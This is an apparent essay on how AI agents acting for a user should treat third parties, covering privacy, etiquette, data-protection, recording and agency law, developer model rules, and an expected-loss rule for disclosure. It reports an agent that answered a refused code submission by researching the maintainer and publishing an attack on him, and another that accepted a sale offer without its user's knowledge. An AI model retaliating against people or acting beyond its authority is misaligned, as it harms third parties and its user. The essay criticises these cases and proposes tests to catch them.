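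Declining an invitation usually helps a host who needs a headcount. But a cousin may take an automatic refusal of a wedding invitation as an insult, so the agent should ask Dana first when the occasion matters to the host. Accepting an invitation or offer creates a promise that someone will rely on. Muse accepted an offer for Robb's keyboard without his knowledge, and the buyer wasted an evening.

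The agent should ask everyone before the meeting whether it can record, because it is easier to say no then than in front of colleagues. Some laws require consent, but courtesy calls for it even where the law doesn't. If anyone objects, Dana can ask a colleague for notes instead. Recording can also discourage a frank reply, as could happen with the email to Pike, which warned him that AI Village publishes all conversations with its agents by default.

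Dana should write condolences and apologies herself. Much of their value comes from the sender taking time to think about the other person, and an automatic reply to Sam would fake that. The agent can still remind Dana that she hasn't answered Sam's email, or correct her spelling. If the agent drafts a message and Dana reads it, changes it and means it, the message is hers, though some people would still feel cheated if they learned that an agent wrote the first draft.

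An agent haggling over the theatre ticket should limit how many times it asks. A person usually gives up after asking twice for a refund, but an agent can send a tenth counter-offer as easily as the first. The agent should say what it is authorized to agree to, make one appeal if it has a reason to, and then leave the matter to Dana.

### An agent that answered a refusal with an attack

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and claimed that it made one operation 36% faster. The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the submission because he had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent wrote in *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) that it then searched Shambaugh's past contributions, accused him of hypocrisy in a blog post and linked to the post under the closed submission. It listed "Research is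 weaponizable" among the things it had learned.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he refused the code because Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to spare the volunteers who review it. He had also written up this task to give beginners an easy way into the project, and had spent longer on the write-up than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having.

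He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link straight to its post. This is his own informal count of comments about himself, but an agent's complaint can evidently win support against a person who did nothing unusual.

It remains unclear how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh found that it was active for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours in. Its anonymous operator later claimed not to have ordered or reviewed the post, and said they often answered the agent's questions with lines such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also shared the agent's instructions, which included "Don't stand down". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing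 as an agent. Willison (2026), in a short post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought that such an agent might do this alone but noted that anyone could easily prompt one to do it.

The agent later published an apology, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. A human who did the same would look insincere. The operator said their only correction was to tell the agent to act more professionally.

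Rathbun disclosed on its website that it was an AI agent, and the agent that emailed Pike disclosed in the email that an AI had written it. Both still did harm. Identification helps the other person decide how to respond, but Shambaugh also needed to know who could stop the agent, and therefore calls for rules that make agents traceable to their operators. Naming the AI model doesn't identify the operator. The email to Pike named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as its sender, and Willison reports that some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the project.

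### Why the user's own manners are a poor guide

An agent may be impolite even if its user is polite, because most manners assume that acting takes the sender some effort. Suppose Dana takes ten minutes to write a thank-you note that takes one minute to read. She will write only to people whose help mattered to her, and they will probably be glad to hear from her. If her agent writes the notes, it might send a hundred because they take none of her time. The recipients would then spend a hundred minutes in total reading notes that Dana may not remember sending. "Always thank people who help you" is good advice when Dana writes the notes herself, but it may not be when her agent writes them.

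A note takes up the recipient's time however little effort it took to write, so Dana will not notice when her agent goes too far. The Facebook apps that collected friends' data caused a similar problem. The burden also adds up across users. If 200 people each let an agent send one courteous suggestion to the same volunteer, the volunteer loses a weekend even though nobody was rude. JupyterHub's *Generative AI/LLM Contribution Policy* raises this concern, saying that AI tools are rapidly overburdening code reviewers on many open-source projects.

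Bad manners also do more harm at scale. Shambaugh points out that a malicious person used to be able to ruin a few lives at a time, while someone with a hundred agents could target thousands of people.

### Whether the recipient's or the venue's rules should govern

NumPy's *AI Policy*, Palaeoverse's *AI policy*, Numba's *AI Tool Use Policy* and webpack's *AI Usage Policy* set different limits on what these software projects will accept from AI.

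| Project | What AI may do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy | Translate or correct the contributor's own words | Write to the developers, check any generated code and submit it |
| Palaeoverse | Generate code, if the contributor says which parts | Review the code, open the request and talk to the maintainers |
| Numba | Help with reviews, if people opt in and a human stays in the loop | Approve whatever an agent does in the project's spaces |
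| webpack | Help with any part of a contribution | Read all of it before asking for a review, and answer questions about it |

The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* is stricter and allows no contributions by agents. The Carpentries teaches computing skills to researchers, and its team also received a thank-you note from AI Village. An agent can't tell from its user's habits which of these rules applies, but it can read the rule before it acts.

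The venue's rules should come first in a shared space, because they protect everyone there. Within them, a recipient can ask for less contact, or waive a courtesy that protects only that person. Neither the recipient nor the user can waive anything on others' behalf, so one colleague's consent to a recording doesn't cover the rest of the meeting. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini already lean towards this distinction. In the scenarios that Borah and colleagues wrote, they were more likely to set a custom aside when the recipient wanted to than when only the person acting did.

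Rathbun objects that a project should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it, and that refusing agents is gatekeeping. The objection fails in Shambaugh's case because he had set up the task to teach beginners, and accepting even a faster function from an agent would have defeated that purpose. It is stronger when refusing an agent would hurt the person it acts for. A company could hang up on every agent to make subscriptions harder to cancel, and a landlord could ignore repair requests because software wrote them. Someone who can't easily speak on the phone might depend on an agent to reach a clinic.

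Whether the agent should respect a refusal to deal with it depends on whether the user still has a workable way to make the request. NumPy's developers still accept contributions that a person submits, and they make an exception for translation, so someone with little English can take part. If the landlord doesn't answer Dana's own letters or calls either, her agent doesn't have to defer to him and may keep writing to him in her name, openly and at a reasonable rate. It still shouldn't pretend to be her. A private person owes her much less than a landlord does, so a stranger may refuse to hear from an agent for any reason or none.

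### Draft, identify, send or hold

1. **Draft.** Write the exact message, and note what each recipient will have to do because of it. Check whether the place has rules about agents.
2. **Identify.** Say that an AI assistant is writing, for whom, and how to reach that person. If the user has read and approved the exact words, the message can go out as the user's own unless the venue forbids it.
3. **Send or hold.** Send it if the recipients would expect to hear about this from the user and a second message could correct any mistake. Hold it for the user if it is a first contact with a stranger, makes a promise, offers an apology or sympathy, criticises someone, or follows a refusal.

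For the dinner group, the draft might read: "This is Dana's AI assistant. Dinner moves from the 12th to the 19th. Please tell Dana if that doesn't suit you." The last sentence matters because nobody has checked the new date with the group, and anyone who is free can ignore it. The friends expect this kind of news from Dana and can easily ask her about it, so the agent may send the message without showing it to her first. If it finishes the draft at midnight, it should wait until morning to send it, since nobody needs to know sooner. If the group has agreed to keep bots out, the agent should give Dana the text to post herself.

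If a friend then replies, "Hope everything's all right?", the agent should leave the answer to Dana. The friend is asking how she is, and an honest reply would soon bring up Sam.

A tester can check an agent for bad manners by giving it a long contact list and a generous goal, such as thanking everyone who helped Dana this year. The tester then counts how many people the agent writes to without asking Dana, and checks whether it reports success when nobody has answered. In a second test, one recipient politely refuses a request and gives a reason. A well-behaved agent accepts the refusal, asks one question about it, or reports back to Dana. If the agent starts searching into the recipient's past, the tester should stop the run.

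## What the law and agent developers already decide

Laws on data protection, recording and disclosure apply to some of what Dana's agent does, whatever she or whoever sets its defaults prefers. The company that trained the agent's model has also written rules for it. These laws and rules bind the companies more firmly than they bind Dana, and they give little guidance on which message she should send.

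### Friends' data and the household exemption

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about them, but it does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", so Dana needs no legal basis to mention Sam's illness over dinner.

The EU's Court of Justice limited this exemption in two cases under an earlier law that also contained it. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer in Sweden had published web pages about her parish colleagues, which mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The court held that the exemption covers private and family life, but not publication to an unlimited number of people on the internet. It also treated the foot injury as health data, which the law protects more strictly, and by that standard Sam's chemotherapy is certainly health data too.

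In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man whose home had been attacked put a camera under his eaves. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite, and the police used the recording to identify two suspects after someone broke a window. The court read the exemption narrowly and held that filming even part of a public space is not purely personal. The recording could still be lawful, because Ryneš could argue that he had a legitimate interest in protecting his home.

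Dana's message resembles neither case. It goes to six friends, and the GDPR's preamble gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples of household activity. Running the agent on a company's servers probably doesn't change this, because ordinary webmail sits on a company's servers too. Her claim to the exemption is weaker if the agent posts publicly or handles her work email. It is less clear whether the exemption covers an agent that keeps a page on everyone she deals with, as Meta's Muse can. Dana could keep such notes in a diary, but a court that reads the exemption as narrowly as in *Ryneš* might treat an automatic file on dozens of people differently.

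The company that runs Dana's agent can't rely on her exemption. According to the same preamble, the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for people's household processing. Sam therefore has little claim under the GDPR against Dana, but may have one against the company.

### What regulators have said about agents

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. Its firmest point, as summarised by the law blog Inside Privacy, is that organisations remain fully responsible for how their agents use personal information, however independently the agents act. In its announcement, the ICO (2026) promised to work with developers and deployers during the year so that they know what the law requires.

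The regulator was less definite about which organisation that is. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI* lists the difficulty of assigning these roles among the new risks, along with overly broad purposes and agents that process more information than they need for the task. If Dana's agent passes a booking to another company's agent, Sam might have to work out which of several firms to complain to. The ICO's report gave no detailed guidance on solutions, according to Data Protection Report (2026), but the regulator is developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

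Data minimisation is the principle that an agent should process only the data it needs. At the symposium that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe, Noah Apthorpe compared it with contextual integrity and argued that each catches problems the other misses. Suppose Dana's agent reads all her mail from the past year to find out why the dinner is moving. No social norm stops Dana from rereading her own mail, but the search goes far beyond what the task requires. An agent could also claim that it needed Sam's diagnosis to write a convincing excuse, but a norm about illness would still count against using it.

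Most US states lack a comprehensive privacy law, and the country has no legal framework for AI agents, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026). General laws on recording, contracts and fraud still apply. In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues collected the documented privacy controls of 30 AI products from 18 companies. Only 6 of the 30 let users opt out of having people review their data, and companies documented the default state of 40% of the settings and actions.

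The audit covered controls for users, administrators and developers, so even a product with a perfect score could still have offered Sam no controls. Some private modes also keep data, with Claude storing incognito chats for 30 days and Gemini storing temporary chats for 72 hours. If Dana pasted Sam's email into one of these chats, the company would hold it for that long without Sam knowing.

### Recording calls and meetings

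US federal law allows someone to record a call if one party consents, and that party can be the person recording. California and about ten other states require the consent of everyone on a confidential call. People on the same call can therefore be subject to different rules if they are in different states.

The California Supreme Court resolved a conflict between two states' recording laws in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006). Employees of a brokerage in Atlanta had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them, which Georgia law allowed. The court asked which state's policy would be harmed more if the other's law applied. Applying California's law would do little harm to Georgia's policy, because a firm that tells its clients about the recording complies with both laws. California's protection would be weak if any firm could avoid it by calling from another state.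 The court therefore applied California's law, but it refused to award damages for past calls because the firm could reasonably have relied on Georgia's law.

A court has already endorsed something close to a strictest-norm default for recording, though courts in other states may weigh conflicts between recording laws differently. An agent often can't tell where the other person is, so asking before it records is both polite and legally safer.

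Even one-party consent may not allow Dana's agent to record the work meeting she misses. If nobody present has agreed to the recording, it is doubtful that Dana counts as a party to the conversation, since she isn't there.

The lawsuits over AI note-takers concern a different question, whether the company behind the software is listening in. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in a federal court in California in August 2025, the plaintiff had no Otter account but had joined a video meeting where Otter's note-taker was running. He alleges that Otter recorded participants without everyone's consent and used the recordings to train its models. A suit filed in Illinois that December accuses Fireflies.ai, another note-taking service, of collecting the voiceprints of people in a meeting.

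An earlier ruling favours such plaintiffs. In February 2025, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about software that transcribed customer service calls. She held that, at that stage, it was enough that Google could use the calls for its own purposes. Other judges have required evidence that a company actually did so. Under the broader test, whether Dana's agent breaks the law could depend on the developer's terms for reusing recordings, which she has probably never read.

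### Telling people who is calling, and for whom

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A restaurant that gets a call from Dana's agent should therefore learn that the caller is an AI. The requirement is less clear for a text that Dana has read and approved, because her friends may be interacting with her rather than with the system.

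The duty does not cover whom the AI works for, which Scott Shambaugh needed to know when an agent attacked him online. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, does cover this. It applies to the relationship between the agent and the person represented, called the principal, and to the agent's dealings with outsiders. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) use American agency law to identify what developers of shopping agents have neglected.

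A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked, and implied authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the task requires. If Dana asks an assistant to send a parcel overnight for up to $100, the assistant may choose the courier. If the assistant spends $150 without permission, the assistant may owe Dana the extra $50. The assistant also owes her loyalty, so an assistant who buys goods for her for $9,000 can't bill her $10,000 and keep the difference.

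Outsiders get other protections:

- **Disclosure.** If the agent says who the principal is and has authority to make the deal, the contract binds the principal and the outsider. If the agent hides the principal, the outsider can hold the agent to it.
- **Apparent authority.** If the principal has made the agent look authorised, for instance by giving them a job title, the outsider can hold the principal to the deal even if the agent exceeded their instructions.
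- **Warranty of authority.** An agent who acts without authority can be liable to an outsider who loses money by relying on it.

In the Toronto keyboard sale, Muse dealt with the buyer from Matt Robb's account. If Robb had put a human assistant in that position, the buyer could have argued that the assistant had apparent authority and that Robb was bound by the price. The buyer could also have sued a human assistant who acted without authority, but nobody can recover money from software. Riedl and Desai warn that a software agent is not a legal agent, so courts may borrow these rules without adopting all of them.

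They expect existing safeguards to limit many accidents, because sellers verify payment and banks can often reverse mistaken purchases. That is convincing for groceries, but these safeguards can't undo a message that reveals Sam's illness. They also propose that developers train agents to be loyal to the user and to disclose whom they represent. Restaurants, for example, could then turn away bots that resell tables while accepting a customer's own agent.

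Agency law does little to protect Sam, because the only outsiders it protects are those who deal with the agent, and Sam doesn't. The limits of the agent's implied authority give it some reason to leave out the treatment, since the group can move the dinner without knowing about it. But those limits protect Dana, and she can remove them by telling the agent to give the full reason.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

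OpenAI publishes the behaviour it wants from its models in its Model Spec. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, responds to models taking more consequential actions, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, published in January 2026, which *Claude's Constitution* describes as "the final authority" on the company's vision for its model Claude. The table compares how the two documents treat people other than the user.

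| Issue | OpenAI's Model Spec, 29 October 2026 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Their privacy | Keep confidences out of messages to others, including confidences about the user's friends | Weigh their privacy against the other interests at stake |
| Honesty towards them | Don't invent facts to get the user what they want | Almost never lie to anyone, even kindly |
| Whose instructions count | OpenAI's, then the developer's, then the user's | Mainly Anthropic's, then those of businesses that build on Claude, then the user's |

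OpenAI's examples closely resemble Dana's problem. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user who mentioned her pregnancy in another conversation asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant. The email should mention only dietary restrictions. In another, the user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking, and ChatGPT should write a birthday invitation to ramen and mini-golf that doesn't mention his sobriety. By analogy, an agent built on OpenAI's models should not name Sam or the chemotherapy unless Dana asks it to.

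Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Leo's invitation fits that criticism, because leaving out his sobriety harms nobody. Dana's friends, though, may expect a reason, and Leo's case doesn't show an agent whether "a friend needs me" reveals too much, or what to do if Dana asks for the full reason.

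The honesty rules forbid some lies that many people would tell. Dana might protect Sam by telling the group that she had double-booked. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude shouldn't tell even a white lie like that, though it may decline to give a reason. In OpenAI's example, the user wants ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for the bereaved. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family, and should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

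Neither company's rules let Sam give the agent orders, so the agent should treat a request for secrecy in Sam's email as evidence of what Sam wants. This protects Dana from strangers who try to direct the agent, such as through the malicious website instructions that OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warned about. But it also means Sam's wishes affect the message only if the agent gives them weight. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests.

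The October 2026 update also made controlling and reporting side effects a user-level principle, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). In the 2025 version, users could override defaults at that level. If that still holds, a user could relax some protections for people outside the conversation, although OpenAI's firmer rules would still apply.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. A developer who builds on either company's model therefore has to test whether it would leave Sam out.

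| Question | Who has decided it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| May Dana tell friends privately about Sam? | The GDPR leaves this to her | Whether the exemption covers an agent that keeps files on her contacts |
| Who answers for Sam's data on the servers? | The GDPR and the ICO put responsibility on organisations | Which company is the controller, and how Sam would find out |
| May the agent record a call? | The recording laws of the places involved; in California, *Kearney* favours the stricter one | Whether an absent user can consent, and when a note-taker's maker is eavesdropping |
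| Must the agent say that it is an AI? | The EU's AI Act, if it deals directly with people | Whether this covers a message the user approved, and whether the agent must name the user |
| Is Dana bound by what it agrees to? | Agency law, for human agents | How far courts will apply the same rules to software |
| May it lie to protect Sam? | Anthropic rules this out almost entirely; OpenAI forbids inventing facts for the user's gain | How to refuse a reason without seeming cold |
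| Can Sam give it instructions? | Neither company lists third parties among those it takes orders from | How much weight Sam's wishes should have against Dana's |
| Which message should it send? | OpenAI's examples favour leaving out the illness | Whether to give a vague reason or none, and what to do if Dana wants to give the full one |

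## Choosing among the user's norm, the third party's and the average

Dana's agent could send several different messages within the law and the developers' rules, so whoever sets its default has to decide whose expectations it follows. Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, argue that aligning an assistant involves four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society at large. They propose taking account of the claims and responsibilities of each. Sam falls under society at large, along with the dinner group and people who have no connection to the dinner, so a designer still has to work out how much weight Sam's claim should have against Dana's.

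### The user's norm

People generally expect an assistant to take the side of the person it works for. If Dana's agent weighed her wishes no more heavily than a stranger's, she would have little reason to give it access to her inbox. She also answers for what it writes, since her friends will hold a cold or indiscreet message against her. Adults normally decide for themselves how frank to be with friends, and an agent that trimmed every message to suit other people's taste would be making that decision for her.

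The legal model for the loyalty argument is the fiduciary, someone such as a trustee or lawyer who must act in another person's interest. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the idea to assistants, like Dana's, that people come to rely on over a long time while the developer keeps control over how they behave. But the paper is about what a developer owes its users, and it focuses mainly on assistants that serve the developer at the user's expense. On that view, the agent shouldn't let a restaurant's payments to the developer influence where the dinner is held. Fiduciaries owe their duties to particular beneficiaries, and Sam isn't one of them. The paper therefore gives Dana a strong claim against the developer but leaves open what she may do with Sam's news.

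Following Dana's norm is a problem because Sam would bear most of the harm. If the co-worker hears about the chemotherapy and Sam loses a project over it, Dana can't take the news back by apologising.

A defender of the user's norm can reply that Dana could always tell the group everything herself, even tonight over the phone. Sam chose to confide in her, presumably with some idea of how discreet she is, so an agent that follows her norm leaves Sam no worse off than before. I think this reply is better than it first looks, but it assumes the agent does what Dana would do if she read the same draft. Dana would see the co-worker's name on the list of recipients and probably stop. An agent that has learned "Dana tells her friends why plans change" applies her habit without her second thoughts. So the reply supports letting Dana decide when she reads the message, but gives much less support to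 an agent that applies her general norm to Sam without asking.

These objections to following the user's norm don't apply when the information is only about her. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* gives the example of a user who gave a bank her full Social Security number to open an account. If the same bank asks for part of the number for the same purpose, her earlier decision already covers the request, which settles the matter more clearly than a survey of what most people accept could.

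### The third party's norm

If Sam stands to lose most, the agent could follow Sam's norm instead. As a default, this would also help Dana, because people who know that her agent applies her standards rather than theirs may start to leave things out of their emails to her.

Third parties don't all share a norm. Sam may want silence while a friend in the group, also a third party, thinks she deserves an explanation. A designer can settle this by giving the subject's norm priority on what to reveal, since the friend loses only an explanation. But the agent usually doesn't know the subject's norm. In Guo and colleagues' study, two people in the same role and situation agreed only slightly more often than chance, so the agent can't infer what Sam would want revealed just from knowing that Sam is the subject. It has to rely on a more general norm, such as the custom that patients decide who hears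 of their illness.

The other difficulty is that some subjects have bad reasons for wanting silence. Suppose a builder took Dana's deposit and never came back, and a neighbour writes to ask whether the builder is reliable. The builder, as the subject of the answer, would much rather the agent said nothing. An agent that always followed the subject's wishes would not warn the neighbour, even though the builder is likely to cheat again.

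The defender can point out that a norm isn't a preference. The builder may prefer silence, but no shared expectation obliges his customers to keep quiet for him. That reply answers the builder's case, but not the case of a friend who tells Dana in confidence that he still drives, although his doctor told him to stop after a seizure, and who has offered her nephew a lift on Saturday. Here an ordinary norm about illness does favour silence, and following it could get the child killed.

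The default therefore needs an exception for danger, but an agent is badly placed to apply it alone. It has only one email to go on and may have misread a joke, and it could do a lot of damage by writing to the nephew's parents on its own initiative. It does much better to show Dana the email and the date of the lift at once, because she can phone the friend and her sister within minutes.

### The population average

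The average norm is the only one of the three that a designer can measure before the agent goes on sale, and people can also know it in advance. If every agent followed it, a third party such as Sam would be treated the same by a gossip's agent and a very private friend's agent, and neither agent would need stored information about Sam to do so.

Following the average disadvantages people who differ from the majority. About 74% of answers in Guo and colleagues' study accepted the general, anonymous version of a message. If a thousand agents each sent such a message about a different person because most people accept it, and the people described resembled the participants, about 260 of them would be uncomfortable with it. Someone stricter than average about one message tends to be stricter about the next, so the errors would fall repeatedly on the same people.

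The average may also fit people less well when an agent sends the message. An earlier version of Guo and colleagues' paper used Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance, to measure agreement.

| Role | Agreement when a person sends | Agreement when an AI assistant sends |
|---|---|---|
| Senders | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Recipients | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Subjects | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The drop was significant for senders and recipients but not for subjects. The exact figures are as uncertain as the study's other comparisons of the two kinds of sending, but they suggest that a designer who uses an average from studies of human messages will overestimate how many people that average suits.

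An average also depends on whom one counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people in one country and 40% in another accept "a friend needs me". A survey that draws three-quarters of its participants from the first country finds 55% in favour, and one that draws three-quarters from the second finds 45%. An agent that follows the majority would send the message in the first case but not in the second, even though opinion within each country is the same. A developer who names no population still makes a choice, because the model's estimate of the average leans towards the United States.

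Averaging over a narrower group helps somewhat, because people who have been seriously ill are a better guide to Sam than people in general. A better reply is to use the average as evidence about Sam instead of letting it settle the question. If 26% of people object to a message, Sam might object too, even though the majority accepts it. Whether the agent should send the message then depends on how bad it would be to send one Sam objects to, compared with withholding one Sam would accept.

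### Weighing the two mistakes

All three defaults have the agent ask what is fitting. Ebead and colleagues gave some of their simulated people a decision procedure of this kind, in which they ask what sort of situation they are in, what sort of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. They gave others a "rational" procedure, which compares the options by their expected consequences. An agent can do the second with three quantities:

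- *p* is the chance that someone affected objects to the message.
- *L* is the loss if the agent shares and someone objects.
- *w* is the loss if the agent withholds something that everyone would have accepted.

If the agent shares, it makes a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it withholds, it makes a mistake only when nobody would have objected, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *w*. Sharing is better when

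*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *w*

Adding *p* × *w* to both sides gives *p* × (*w* + *L*) < *w*, so the agent should share when

*p* < *w* / (*w* + *L*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the agent shares whatever most people accept. An agent that follows the majority is therefore treating telling a group too much as no worse than telling it too little. That is reasonable for news of a restaurant closure but hard to defend for news of a friend's cancer. As *L* grows, the threshold falls towards zero, and the agent ends up following the strictest plausible norm.

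The survey's acceptance rates give a rough *p* for each draft that mentions a friend. The last column shows the largest *L* at which the agent would still send the draft.

| Draft | *p* | If *L* is 2*w* (threshold 0.33) | If *L* is 4*w* (threshold 0.20) | Largest *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A friend needs me" | 0.26 | Send | Hold back | 2.8*w* |
| A friend's hospital treatment, if nobody can guess who | 0.32 | Send, just | Hold back | 2.1*w* |
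| A friend's hospital treatment, if the co-worker can guess | 0.49 | Hold back | Hold back | 1.0*w* |
| The full reason, with Sam's name | 0.67 | Hold back | Hold back | 0.5*w* |

Sharing the full reason would be justified only if Dana's friends would lose more than twice as much from not hearing it as Sam would lose from their hearing it. The true value of *p* is probably higher than 0.67, because that figure includes people judging messages about themselves.

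When *L* is 2*w*, two drafts pass the threshold. To choose between them, the agent has to calculate how much better each is than sending only the date, using (1 − *p*) × *w* − *p* × *L*. With *w* set to 1, "a friend needs me" is better by 0.22 and the anonymous hospital draft by only 0.04. The vaguer draft is therefore the better choice unless the friends care a good deal about the word "hospital".

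These values of *p* are less precise than their two decimal places imply, because none of the survey's scenarios involved a dinner. They also describe one person's reaction, whereas the rule depends on whether anyone affected would object. Suppose the message affects three people: Sam, the co-worker, and the friend whom the group might mistake for the patient. If each has an independent 26% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.74³, or about 60%, and the message fails the rule even if the two mistakes are nearly equal.

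The larger uncertainty is the ratio of *L* to *w*. Raising it from two to four reverses the answer for "a friend needs me", and none of the surveys measured it. The rule is still useful because it requires developers to write down how much worse one mistake is than the other, and others can then dispute the number.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up losses as though one person bore them all. In Dana's case, *w* falls on her and her friends, and *L* falls on Sam. Suppose Sam's loss is twelve times as bad as one friend's puzzlement at getting no reason. If Dana writes to one friend, the threshold is 1/13, or about 0.08, and the agent leaves the friend in need out of the message. If she writes to six, their puzzlement adds up to 6, the threshold rises to 6/18, or about 0.33, and the agent mentions the friend in need. The larger audience makes the disclosure easier to justify, though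 Sam gains nothing from it and probably loses more.

The rule also treats both mistakes as final, but only giving a reason is irreversible. If Dana holds back tonight, she can still give the group a reason next week, after she has spoken to Sam, so the only harm is from the delay. If that harm is a quarter of *w* and *L* is 2*w*, the threshold is 0.25 / 2.25, or 0.11, and even "a friend needs me" should wait.

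A third omission works in the opposite direction, because the rule counts a loss from withholding only when nobody objects. The builder is certain to object to any warning about him, so *p* equals 1 and the agent would never answer the neighbour, however many deposits the builder went on to take. A designer could add a term for the harm that silence does to others, but the agent would then have to estimate that harm too, from the same few emails.

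### Dividing the message by whose information it is

Each default is at its most convincing about a different part of what an agent does, so a designer can divide the work among them:

1. For information about the user, the agent follows the user's norm.
2. For information about anyone else, it follows that person's known wishes. If it doesn't know them, it follows the norm of the context the information came from.
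3. For manners, it follows the recipient's norm.

In Ebead and colleagues' scenarios, sharing is appropriate only if the current activity calls for the information and the person asking is its rightful recipient. This is a workable test for the context's norm in the second part. Suppose Dana has offered to arrange Sam's lift home from the hospital, and her agent knows the time of the appointment.

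| Who asks for the time | Does the activity call for it? | Is this the rightful recipient? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend in the dinner group, out of curiosity | No | No | Withholds |
| A driver for the hospital's transport service, chatting in the dinner group | No | Only when at work | Withholds |
| A neighbour who offers to pass it on to the transport service | Yes | No | Withholds |
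| The transport service, to book the lift | Yes | Yes | Shares |

An agent that always kept quiet would handle the top three rows correctly but leave Sam at the hospital. Agents are most likely to make a mistake on the third row. In Ebead and colleagues' baseline runs, the simulated people, all played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, withheld the information whenever neither condition was true and shared it whenever both were. They shared it more often when the need was real but the person was wrong than when the person was suitable but had no current need. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, but a true reason offered by the wrong person is a natural way to fool any agent, and a tester should try it.

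The third part of the rule concerns tone, timing and form. Borah and colleagues mention a user who prefers honesty and wonders whether to correct a co-worker in public where local custom favours indirect feedback. Under the divided rule, the agent would make the correction privately and gently. The user still decides whether to correct the co-worker, but the agent follows the co-worker's expectations about how to do it.

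An agent shouldn't always follow the recipient's norm, though. If a host expects guests to eat what is on the table and Dana has a nut allergy, her agent should tell the host about the allergy. The models that Borah and colleagues tested set customs aside more readily for reasons of health, safety or identity than for habit or convenience. That seems sensible for an agent too.

### Running it on Dana's message

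The agent may tell the group that Dana can't come on the 12th, because her absence is information about her, and her friends give one another real reasons. It leaves out the illness, which is information about Sam. Sam didn't say in the email whether the dinner group could know, so the agent relies on the context. Sam told Dana in order to have company at the hospital, the group can move the dinner without knowing about the illness, and no one in the group has a role in the treatment.

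"A friend needs me" falls between the two parts because it is about Dana but alludes to Sam, so the expected-loss rule is useful here. If nobody in the group could guess who the friend is, *p* is about 0.26. If Sam's co-worker is in the group, the closest match in the survey is the general message about "our close friend", where *p* is 0.43. That is too high if *L* is 2*w*, so the agent leaves out the friend as well.

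As a matter of etiquette, the group would expect to know who is writing and to have a say in the new date, so the agent might write, "This is Dana's AI assistant. Dana can't make the 12th after all and would like to move dinner to the 19th. Please tell her if that doesn't suit you."

None of the four drafts Dana's agent started with contained this sentence. Each applied one person's norm to the whole message, so each either revealed something that was Sam's to tell or left out something that was Dana's. Some of her friends may still want more detail. Dana can tell them more, and if she asks the agent to do so, it should remind her that the rest is Sam's news and that a colleague of Sam's will read the message.

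### Where the divided rule fails

Suppose Dana's former partner, Alex, has come to her building three times this month and shouted through her door. Afterwards he wrote, "Let's keep this between us." Dana's agent asks the caretaker not to let him in, and the caretaker asks why. The answer is information about Alex, and the agent knows he wants it kept private. So under the second part of the rule, the agent should refuse to explain, and the caretaker may well then let Alex in.

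That result is plainly wrong, because the rule puts the subject's wishes ahead of the context's norm, under which the caretaker needs the reason and is the right person to have it. A designer can fix this by letting the agent override a request for secrecy when someone needs the information for protection from the person who made the request. The same exception removes the builder's veto. It is also risky, because the agent has only Dana's side, and Alex's agent could use the exception to spread his complaints about her. The agent should therefore report only what Dana saw and heard, tell only the person who can act on it, and have Dana approve the wording.

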